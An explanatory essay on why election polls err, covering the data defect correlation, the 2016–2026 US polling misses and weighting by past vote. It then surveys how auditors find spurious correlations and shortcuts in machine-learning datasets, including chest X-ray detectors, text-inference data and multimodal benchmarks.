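The identity follows from the fact that the gap between the two averages equals the covariance between answering and supporting Trump, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, here √(f(1 − f)) for answering and σ for support. Dividing by f leaves the three factors. The result is exact however the pollster found the respondents, but it assumes that they answer truthfully.

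Meng guessed that all the polls late in the 2016 campaign might together have reached 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Suppose the electorate is evenly divided, and 0.95 percent of Trump's supporters answer compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. The correlation is then only −0.005, but the error is

−0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 = −0.025.

The combined poll puts Trump at 47.5 percent instead of 50. A truly random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same 2.5 points, because √(0.25/400) = 0.025. In that sense the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. But the usual margin of error is calculated from the number of responses, so it would be less than 0.07 points for the combined poll and 5 points for the random sample. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong estimate.

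Doubling the sample might not reduce the error. If 1.9 percent of Trump's supporters and 2.1 percent of other people answered, his share in the poll would still be 47.5 percent. The correlation would strengthen to −0.007, and 4.6 million responses would still be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

Meng estimated the correlation from a large online survey, the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, using the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters. It averaged about −0.005 across the states for Trump's supporters and was close to zero for Hillary Clinton's. The two need not be equal and opposite, because respondents could also be undecided or back a third candidate. Before weighting, the usual 95 percent confidence intervals contained Trump's true vote share only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont.

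That survey reached roughly one voter in 4,000, so applying its correlation to a sample of one in 100 assumes that the correlation stays the same as a sample grows. The identity allows it to change, and in the doubling example it did. It is safer to conclude that a poll with a 2.5-point bias can be no more accurate than about 400 random interviews, whatever its size.

### The same test in 2024

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis on the 2024 edition of the survey, which had 60,000 respondents. The polling firm YouGov builds the sample by drawing people from census data and finding the members of its online panel who most resemble them in traits such as gender and race.

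The correlation for Trump's supporters was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout. Using the first figure, Chooi calculated that almost every state's sample, even the 4,222 respondents in Texas, was worth between 12 and 22 random interviews. West Virginia's sample was worth 27.

These numbers are less mysterious in percentage points. The survey reached about one voter in 3,000, so a correlation of −0.0044 means an error in Trump's share of

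0.0044 × √3,000 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12 points.

A random sample of 17 people would typically miss by that much. Dividing the share of voters sampled in each state by 0.0044² reproduces the state figures, so they combine one national correlation with small differences in survey coverage between states and are not separate measurements.

Refusals to answer don't account for all of the 12 points. In the survey, 13.2 percent of respondents chose another candidate, said they wouldn't vote, or were unsure. Chooi's calculation counts them all as not supporting Trump, then compares his share of respondents with his share of the votes cast. Someone who plans to stay at home therefore lowers Trump's share in the survey but doesn't affect his share in the election.

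Limiting the sample to likely or confirmed voters removes most of this problem, but the typical error across states falls only from 13 points to 11 or 12. The correlation falls further, partly because a smaller sample lowers f, and the same error in points gives a smaller correlation when f is lower. Chooi also tried counting all unsure respondents as Trump supporters, and the survey still underestimated his support across the states.

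A bigger reservation is that Chooi analysed the sample before its final weighting. He had good reason to, because the final weights use the election result and would remove the error automatically. But pollsters weight their samples before they publish, and the average state poll in 2024 missed the lead by only 3 points. The replication is good evidence that matching people on demographic traits did not make the panel politically representative, although it doesn't measure the error in a finished poll.

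### What weighting has to achieve

Meng extends the identity to cover weighted samples:

error = ρ′ × √((1 − f + c²)/f) × σ.

Here ρ′ is the correlation between support for Trump and a person's weight, with the weight set to zero for anyone who didn't answer. The new term, c, is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their mean. Unequal weights make the second factor larger, so weighting reduces the error only if it shrinks the correlation enough to more than offset that increase. The reduction needed is usually small. In the 2016 example, the invented weights for graduates and non-graduates raise the second factor by less than 5 percent.

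It is hard to tell whether the correlation has shrunk, because everyone in a sample answered the poll, and the sample alone can't show how they differ from people who didn't. Pollsters learn the size of the remaining error when officials count the votes, and by then they can choose better weights only for the next election.

### 2020: education weights and a larger error

By 2020 most state pollsters were using the education weights that many had left out in 2016. The AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2021) found that 92 percent of the late state polls that disclosed their adjustments had accounted for education.

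National polls still missed the lead by an average of 4.5 points in 2020, the most in 40 years, and state polls missed it by 5.1. Most of the error was in the same direction. On average, national polls were 3.9 points too favourable to Joe Biden, and state polls 4.3. Weighting by education was not enough to fix the error, though the error might have been larger without it.

The committee could rule out several other explanations. Late deciders, who had helped Trump in 2016, split evenly in 2020. Trump and Biden supporters who said they would vote were equally likely to do so. Embarrassment about supporting Trump was an unlikely cause, because polls overstated Democrats by even more, 6 points on average, in Senate and governors' races, where he wasn't a candidate.

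Clinton and colleagues then reweighted interviews from several pollsters until they matched the election result. The demographic makeup of the samples barely changed, but the samples needed more Republicans, or more people who had voted for Trump in 2016. Weighting to a reasonable target for the 2016 vote did not remove the whole error, because reproducing the 2020 result required a much larger Trump lead among people who had voted in 2016 than he actually had that year.

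One possible reason is that the Republicans who answered polls were unlike those who didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans are half of all voters and exactly half of a sample. If Trump leads by 90 points among all Republicans but by 82 among those who answer, the poll understates his overall lead by

0.5 × (90 − 82) = 4 points.

Trump's keenest supporters may have refused to take part in polls because he had told his supporters that polls were fake. The committee considered this explanation reasonable, but testing it would require knowing how those who refused had voted. Weighting by party can't correct this kind of error, because the sample already has the right number of Republicans. New voters were another possible source of error, and the committee had no reliable way to check whether polls included enough of them.

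### 2024: smaller errors in the same direction

Polls improved in 2024. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) examined 611 late polls of presidential, congressional and governors' races. The average miss was 3.3 points, down from 5.3 in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. State polls of the presidential race were the most accurate in any presidential year since 1944.

In 2024, the polls overstated Democrats for the third presidential election in a row, by 2.7 points on average. That is most of the 3.3-point average miss, so the remaining error was still largely in the same direction across polls.

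The committee found no method that reliably explained the improvement. Polls weighted by party identification did slightly better, but the firms that used this weighting also differed in other ways. Republican-affiliated pollsters did slightly better too, although they had no such advantage in 2022, when polls didn't overstate support for Democrats. A pollster whose results always lean a little Republican will look skilful whenever other polls overstate support for Democrats.

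Part of the remaining error came from turnout. Turnout rose in counties Trump had won in 2020 and fell in those Biden had won, but most polls assumed the electorate would be distributed much as before. Polls also included too few people who had skipped the 2020 election and voted in 2024, a group that leaned Republican. Within Republican areas, they reached too few Republicans relative to Democrats.

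The polls also agreed with one another unusually well. Pasek and colleagues found no evidence for some observers' suspicion that pollsters had adjusted their numbers to match their competitors'. They attribute the agreement to the wider use of political information in choosing and weighting samples. If many pollsters adjust to the same target, their agreement is only weak evidence that the target is right.

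### Weighting by recalled vote

One such target is the result of the previous election. A pollster asks people how they voted in it, then weights the sample so that their answers match that result. If Trump won by 1.5 points but equal numbers of respondents say they voted for him and for his opponent, the pollster counts his past voters slightly more and his opponent's slightly less.

The method is attractive because most people vote for the same party again. It directly addresses the political imbalance that education weights can miss. Pasek and colleagues conclude that an ideal version could reduce polling errors considerably.

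Weighting by past vote relies on people reporting that vote correctly. If some people who backed the loser now say they backed the winner, the sample will seem to have too many of the winner's voters, and the pollster will give the real ones too little weight. Respondents must also be representative of others who voted the same way, and Republican respondents in 2020 may not have been.

A pollster who weights the likely voters in a sample to match the last result also assumes that both sides will turn out in the same proportions again. Some people who voted last time will stay at home, perhaps more from one party than the other, and new voters have no past vote to match. Pasek and colleagues warned that this weighting can make a new poll reflect the old electorate.

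### November 2026: an error in the other direction

Before the November 2026 midterms, many Democrats remembered 2016 and 2024 and feared that the polls were overstating their support again. One leading polling average showed them winning the national House vote by nine points, according to Political Wire's *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong* (2026), which quotes Marc Novicoff in the *Atlantic*.

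Democrats won the House vote by considerably more than the polls had shown. *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that, with over 116 million votes counted on 10 November, their lead was 13.5 points, the largest for either party since 1974. Three days later, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) projected a final lead of about 14 points, which put the error in the late national polls at about 5 points.

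Individual races showed a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) compared polling averages with early counts in 27 Senate and governors' races. *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026) reports Pew's findings that Democrats beat their polls by at least 2 points in 23 of the races and that the average error was about 4 points.

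*Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists some much larger misses, using the vote count from the day after the election.

| Race | Final polling average | Early result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Senate | Democrat ahead by 2.6 | Democrat ahead by 12.1 | 9.5 |
| Texas, governor | Republican ahead by 2.3 | Democrat ahead by 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Georgia, Senate | Democrat ahead by 8.6 | Democrat ahead by 18 | 9.4 |
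| South Carolina, Senate | Republican ahead by 2.6 | Democrat ahead by 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Ohio, governor | Democrat ahead by 4.5 | Democrat ahead by 7.9 | 3.4 |

Stevenson picked these races because the errors were large, so they aren't typical. Morris used a wider set, combining the national House polls with individual races with at least 95 percent of the vote counted. Democrats beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points, compared with a usual miss of 2.8 points since 1998. That made 2026 the fourth-worst year in his data, after 2020, 1998 and 2016.

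Morris calls it the first time since 2012 that the polls underestimated Democrats overall. But Pasek and colleagues, whose committee included Morris, found that polls also underestimated Democrats in 2022, though only by 0.6 points.

### Why the 2026 polls missed

Keeter reports that Democratic supporters were more likely than Republicans to take surveys before the election, which contradicts the simplest nonresponse explanation, that too few Democrats answered. Democratic supporters were also more interested in the campaign and more likely to vote. After 2020, a pollster who saw too many Democrats in a sample would have had good reason to reduce their weight. But if the enthusiasm that led people to answer a survey also led them to vote, part of the apparent surplus reflected the actual electorate, and the adjustment would have removed it.

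Morris blames pollsters' turnout models. His evidence comes mainly from his own polls, which weight all adults so that their recalled 2024 votes match Trump's 1.5-point win. Respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 recalled favoring Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024. Among people who did vote in 2026, that margin was about 5 points, according to a survey called the Voter Poll.

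The same definite voters favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, slightly more than the projected result. Morris concludes that his polls reached the right people but that turnout models gave many of them too little weight. The models that relied most on people's voting history appear to have done worst. New and infrequent voters, whom Morris discussed in a podcast with the political writer David Nir, strongly favoured Democrats (Morris and Nir, *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*, 2026). A model based on voting history would probably miss them.

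He also checked whether the polls had missed Trump voters who switched parties. In his final poll, 9 percent of Trump's 2024 voters who definitely planned to vote backed Democrats for the House, compared with 7 percent in the Voter Poll. If people who switched had been avoiding surveys, his poll should have included too few of them.

This is fairly good evidence against nonresponse in his own data, but the Voter Poll is also a survey, so people who avoid all surveys could be missing from both. Morris also picked out the definite voters after the result was known, and his final poll gave Democrats a lead of only 12 points. Other pollsters may have had worse samples. A national turnout explanation also has to account for why the errors were over 9 points in Texas, while polls of Pennsylvania's governor's race slightly overstated the Democrat.

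Weighting by past vote could have caused a large error if pollsters applied it to the wrong group. According to the Voter Poll, 97 percent of Harris's past voters backed Democrats for the House and 2 percent backed Republicans, a lead of 95 points. Trump's past voters split 7 to 91, a Republican lead of 84. Suppose a pollster forced likely voters to match Trump's 1.5-point win, when the people who turned out had favoured Harris by 5. Leaving aside people who hadn't voted in 2024, the sample would have 3.25 too few Harris voters per hundred and as many extra Trump voters. It would understate the Democratic lead by

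0.0325 × (95 + 84) = 5.8 points.

That is slightly more than the whole error in the national polls. Morris avoided the problem by weighting all adults to the 2024 result, then allowing likely voters to have a different political balance. He and Nir defend past-vote weighting on the podcast. The calculation doesn't contradict them, because the mistake is to assume that the next electorate will match the last one. A turnout model that relies heavily on voting history rests on much the same assumption, so the two explanations overlap. It is unclear how many pollsters made either mistake, and Keeter thought it too early to settle the cause.

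### When the correction goes out of date

A method of predicting turnout can improve polls in one election and hurt them in the next. In 2024, among the pollsters who answered the AAPOR committee's questionnaire, those who predicted turnout from voter records or detailed models were more accurate than those who relied on respondents' own statements. In 2026, Morris found that respondents' own statements described the electorate well and that models based on past voting did worst. New and irregular voters leaned Republican in 2024 and Democratic in 2026, so polls that missed them erred in opposite directions.

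Correcting directly for an earlier election's error carries the same risk. Chooi used the average data defect correlation from 2016 to adjust the raw 2024 survey. The typical error in Trump's share fell from 13 points to 5, because the bias was similar in both years. But adjusting the published 2026 averages for the 2.7-point Democratic lean of 2024 would have raised the average miss from 3.5 points to about 6.

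The average error in each year's polls has not fallen steadily since 2016. The first five figures are from Pasek and colleagues, and the last is from Morris, who used a slightly longer period and an incomplete count.

| Election | Average error in the lead |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.1 points too Democratic |
| 2018 | 0.1 points too Democratic |
| 2020 | 4.6 points too Democratic |
| 2022 | 0.6 points too Republican |
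| 2024 | 2.7 points too Democratic |
| 2026 | 3.5 points too Republican |

Education weights corrected a real skew, and polls without them would probably have done worse in some of these years. But the weights could only remove the error that came from the wrong mix of education levels. Differences between people with the same education, and changes in who turned out, could still bias most polls in the same direction.

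The typical size (root mean square) of the six errors is 2.9 points, close to the shared error of about 3 points that forecasters could have estimated from presidential polls before 2016. After a decade of better weighting, a forecaster would still have reason to allow for an error of about that size in either party's favour.

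## How data audits work and what they have found

Pollsters learn from election results how wrong they were, but the makers of a hiring tool or a medical model may get no such correction, so they need data audits to find misleading correlations in advance. An auditor would normally start with the easiest checks, which involve only counting. Later checks require a trained model, data from another source, or a second measure of what the model is supposed to predict.

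### Comparing the data with a population

The auditor compares the make-up of the dataset with that of a benchmark population, ideally the people on whom the model will be used. A comparison with census data showed that the 2016 polls included too many college graduates. The right benchmark isn't always obvious. Women make up different shares of an employer's applicants, of computing graduates and of the whole workforce, so a hiring dataset could match one of these shares but not the others.

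Datasets that sound interchangeable can differ greatly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from three American sources in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

| Source | X-rays | Average age | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 46.9 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 63.2 | 34.2% |
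| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 49.6 | 1.0% |

Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All of Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, because an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The comparison shows that Mount Sinai had a higher share of positive X-rays, but not how much of the difference came from sicker patients and how much from looser labels.

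### Tabulating labels against features

Next, the auditor counts how often each label occurs with each feature, including features that describe how the data were collected, such as the hospital or the scanner. In a training set that combines the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai image as for an NIH one. Anything that reveals which hospital an image came from therefore helps predict the disease.

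Early COVID-19 detectors had an even worse problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical training set. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of images taken from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH. Neither source supplied both kinds of image, so a table of label against source would have had two empty cells.

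For text, a common measure of association is pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [ p(word and label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ],

where p is the share of examples. It is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would produce. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied it to two large collections of sentence pairs. Paid workers had read one sentence, called the premise, and written three more: one that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false.

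Sentences containing negations such as "never" were more likely to be false. So were sentences containing the word "cat", probably because many of the original photo captions were about dogs. Length also helped predict the label. In the older collection, half of the sentences with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were labeled "might be true", whereas about half of those with five or fewer were labeled definitely true. Workers had apparently made many true sentences by deleting words from the premise.

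Tables like these are just as useful for newer tests of AI systems. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two sets of questions about images and videos, both generated from templates. In one set, the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2". The other set asked which of two objects was closer. Books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the right answer in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

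Someone still has to think of the features to count. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this step in August 2026 with a pipeline called UNMASK. A language model read 5,000 sentence pairs without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, each written as a short test that a program could run. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty tests, which left 172 patterns. Checking each pattern against three labels takes 516 comparisons, so some links would look significant by chance. The researchers therefore adjusted for the number of comparisons and required each link to reappear in a separate part of the data.

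The ten patterns kept included the best-known ones in this type of data, such as negation, sentence length and words shared by the two sentences. In a collection of online comments, the pipeline recovered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing "male" and "female". A simple ranking of single words by pointwise mutual information (PMI) recovered none, because its top ten words were all insults.

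A person still has to judge which of the links the pipeline finds are spurious. The pipeline's ten patterns for the comments also included terms such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

### Predicting a protected trait

To find out whether proxies remain after an employer has deleted gender from its records, an auditor trains a second model to predict gender from the other features. If the model succeeds, the auditor first examines the features with the largest weights. The auditor needs to know the trait being tested for at least a sample of people, which can be difficult if an organisation never recorded it.

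Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a résumé term predicts gender. In the invented hiring record, the name of a sport appeared on the résumés of 40 of the 200 women and 10 of the 800 men. Guessing "man" for everybody is right 80 percent of the time, and guessing "woman" whenever the sport appears raises that only to 83 percent. But the odds that an applicant is a woman are about 20 times as high when the résumé names the sport as when it doesn't.

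A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The sport alone gives an AUC of 0.59, and a model with thousands of terms could combine many such clues.

Images can also contain proxies. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at hospitals outside the training data. If COVID-19 was more common in one sex in the data, a detector could use sex as a clue even though the data had no column for it.

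Finding a proxy doesn't show that the main model uses it, so the auditor should change the proxy and see whether the predictions change. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, tried this with census records that researchers often use to predict income. The records list some people as "Husband", which reveals gender almost by definition. Changing low-income people's entries to "Husband" flipped 21.18 percent of one network's predictions. After Rodriguez-Alvarez removed capital gains from the data and retrained the network, the figure fell to 7.66 percent.

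This is weak evidence about gender, because the edit also changes marital status, and married people may earn more for other reasons. The paper also assumes that capital gains are a misleading shortcut, which is debatable because they are a form of income.

### Training on a part that should be useless

If a task requires two pieces of information, a model that receives only one should do no better than guessing. Auditors can test this by training a model on just one of the pieces. If it does better than guessing, it is using clues that the task's designers did not intend.

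Gururangan and colleagues tested a simple text classifier with the premise hidden. Without the premise, nobody can know whether "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is true, yet the classifier chose the correct label for 67.0 percent of the sentences in the older collection. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3 percent. On the newer and more varied collection, the classifier scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for the most common label.

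Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also predict the labels of machine-written sentences without the premise. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on sentences from other language models than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models' sentences contain similar patterns.

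Auditors test questions about images by hiding the image and checking whether the model can still answer. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) describes a fuller version of this test with four conditions: image and question, image only, question only, and neither. In the last condition, the model sees only the answer options, so a good score means it can work out the answers from the options alone.

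A model may answer a question about an image correctly without the image, either because its earlier training covered the subject or because the test has a predictable pattern. Brown and colleagues separated these explanations by testing a text-only model twice. They first tested it without training it on any of the test questions. Then they split the test into five parts, trained the model on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been scored. The improvement in score measures how much of the test's pattern a model can learn.

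Training raised the score on the video questions from 24.7 to 42.7. It made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, although GPT-4o had correctly answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Correct guesses on MMMU therefore come mostly from knowledge.

The same method can show whether apparent progress is real. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions from the same templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement evidently had little to do with the video.

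They then removed the 54 percent of questions with the most predictable answers. The trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points, so the widening depended on which questions were removed.

Medical benchmarks have similar faults. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on a public set of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading image-reading models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

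In the same study, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. In the second case, models often described an image they had never received and based their answers on it. An auditor who uses only the explicit instruction to guess will underestimate how well a model can score without the image.

Designers can use this check while they build a dataset. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined tests of whether models recognise unanswerable questions. On one existing test, the wording alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 1.00, because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by removing options or using standard phrases. On the paper's new test, the wording gave an AUC of 0.48 and the image gave 0.47, no better than guessing.

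### Looking for clusters of errors

An auditor can check whether a trained model's mistakes have something in common. One approach is to convert each held-out example into a list of numbers, group similar examples, and compare error rates between the groups. Someone then inspects the groups with the highest error rates. Software can help describe these groups. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, mention an earlier tool called DOMINO that finds groups of images with many errors and describes them in words.

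Auditors can also split a test by whether a suspected shortcut gives the right answer. Gururangan and colleagues called a sentence pair easy if their classifier had labelled it correctly without the premise, and hard otherwise. They tested three strong models that did see the premise. The best scored 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones, a gap that was not visible in its overall score of 86.5 percent. The hard pairs made up a third of the test and accounted for about two-thirds of the model's errors.

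Some of the gap may arise because the pairs that a simple classifier misclassifies could be harder for other reasons. The split is good evidence that the average overstated the models' ability, but weaker evidence that the models were using the same clues as the classifier.

The test data must also contain enough examples that break the pattern. Zech and colleagues describe a possible case involving pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the NIH's positive X-rays show a tube, so a model could learn to detect tubes instead of collapsed lungs. In an emergency department, it would then miss patients who had not yet been treated. An auditor would see these errors as a cluster only with X-rays from enough such patients. Delzer and Bender's automatic grouping tool had the same difficulty when exceptions were rare.

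### Inspecting what drives a decision

An auditor can also check which inputs influenced a particular decision. For an image, this is usually done with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the output. A single map may show only a quirk of one picture, so making maps for a whole dataset and grouping similar ones is more informative.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* and found that a classifier trained on a standard photo collection recognised horses by a photographer's tag on the pictures. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, published in January 2026, describes free tools for repeating the analysis. They display the groups of maps so that a person can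 look through them for suspicious patterns.

Auditors can use saliency maps to choose which features to test, then test them by editing the input. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers swapped these markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one.

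Any edit to an image might change a network's score, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's score more than the marker had, and none lowered the positive image's score more. This is only one pair of images, but it shows how an irrelevant mark can produce an extremely confident error.

The researchers also trained networks to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. The networks changed the markers and borders in the images, and also made the lungs cloudier or clearer. Cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, so the detectors had useful information available as well as misleading information.

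*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about X-rays, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Each X-ray was then swapped for one with the opposite label. Four systems repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right, although those answers were wrong for the new X-rays. Another system answered "yes" whatever the image was. The systems were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the relevant region of the X-ray than when it did not, so a doctor could not have used their confidence to tell these cases apart.

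Ravuru and Srivastava's edits serve the same purpose for text. Removing shared words lowered the probability of the associated label by 11 to 15 points, and removing a pattern from the comments lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. The researchers checked 100 edited sentence pairs by hand, and 94 still had the correct label. The odds of one pattern appearing were ten times as high in text with its label as in other text, yet neither language model relied on it.

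Sound is harder to inspect because a person can't take in a whole clip at a glance. The pipeline that Bolaños and colleagues published in September 2026 silences short stretches of a recording to find the parts that matter most to a classifier. Six audio models describe those parts in words, a language model extracts the recurring ideas, and the pipeline keeps an idea if at least three of the six descriptions support it.

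To test the pipeline, they trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always occurred with a second, irrelevant one. They counted a classifier as having learned the shortcut if it did significantly worse when the second sound was absent. Recall here is the classifier's accuracy on target clips averaged with its accuracy on other clips.

| Target and irrelevant sound | Recall with the irrelevant sound | Recall without it | What the pipeline reported |
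|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Nothing about a clock |

The pipeline clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifier had learned and described the fourth vaguely. It correctly did not flag the clock, which the classifier had not learned to use. This is a promising result from only five pairs.

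Some of the other descriptions were wrong or hard to interpret. For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the pipeline reported "explosion" and "beep". The "explosion" was a mislabeled burst of clapping. The "beep" probably came from music that the pipeline had cut off abruptly, and half of the applause clips it explained had music-related tags. An auditor would have to listen to the clips to find this out.

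### Testing on data from elsewhere

A model that relies on patterns specific to the source of its training data should do worse on data from elsewhere. To test for this, an auditor compares the model's performance on held-out data from the original source with its performance on labelled data from a source not used in training.

Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai together. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first figure overstated how well the network detected pneumonia even at the original hospitals. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. It did better on the mixture because it could give every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

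The network could easily tell the hospitals apart. A second network, trained to identify where an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH's images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai's. Small metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue. Cropping them out would not have hidden the source, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95 percent confidence.

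To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers built five training sets. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the original hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
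| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model trained on the set with equal rates scored worst at the original hospitals and best in Indiana. A developer who chose among these models by their scores at the original hospitals would have picked the least accurate one for Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the pattern fits the theory well.

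Confidence transferred between hospitals even less well than the ranking of patients by risk. A calibrated model gives a line with a slope of 1 when actual risk is plotted against predicted risk. For the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested on the NIH's patients, the slope was 0.047, so a 10-point rise in predicted risk went with a rise of only about half a point in actual risk.

DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers considered other explanations, but simpler networks did no better, and the gap remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Training on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain led to a similar drop.

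In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that changing a model's design had limited effect, while better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that each hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. A model then can't determine the label from the hospital alone, although the hospital could still help it predict the label if disease rates differ between hospitals.

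### Checking what the label measures

The checks so far assume that the label is correct. To test the label itself, the auditor must use a second measure of the intended concept to compare people from different groups who have the same score. If one group does worse on the second measure, the label means different things for the two groups.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health programme accepts patients with predicted costs of at least $10,000. Patients in one group receive $2,000 of care for each chronic illness, and those in another receive $1,600 because they have less access to doctors. A patient in the first group qualifies with five illnesses, but one in the second needs seven.

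*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* found this fault in a real programme by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same risk score. It measured health by signs of uncontrolled illness, which reflect need more directly than spending does, and found that Black patients were sicker. Correcting the disparity would have made Black patients' share of the extra help about 2.6 times as large.

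Newer software does little to make this check easier. The text and audio pipelines search for features that predict the existing label, so they can't be used to check whether that label is the right one. Somebody who knows the subject has to choose and collect a better measure. For COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues suggest labelling X-rays by how much visible evidence of the disease they contain, since an infected person's lungs may look normal. For hiring, an employer could compare the model's scores with applicants' results on a test of the work itself, as long as it also tested some applicants the model had rated poorly.

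### Dataset documentation

Many of these findings depended on someone knowing how the datasets were made. A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and records this information. It typically covers why the makers collected the data, where the examples came from, who is missing, how people or software assigned the labels, what the makers removed, and which uses they advise against.

A record of how data were collected can point an auditor to a fault that is hard to see in the data. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. They learned only after looking through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1 percent) than among emergency patients (32.8 percent).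 A list of scanners by department would have revealed the risk before anyone trained a model.

The instructions given to annotators are also worth recording. The guidelines for the older sentence collection gave workers an example with the words "animals" and "outdoors" in the true sentence, and both words later turned out to be among those most strongly associated with true sentences. The example may have led workers to use these words, and an auditor could have suspected this from reading the guidelines.

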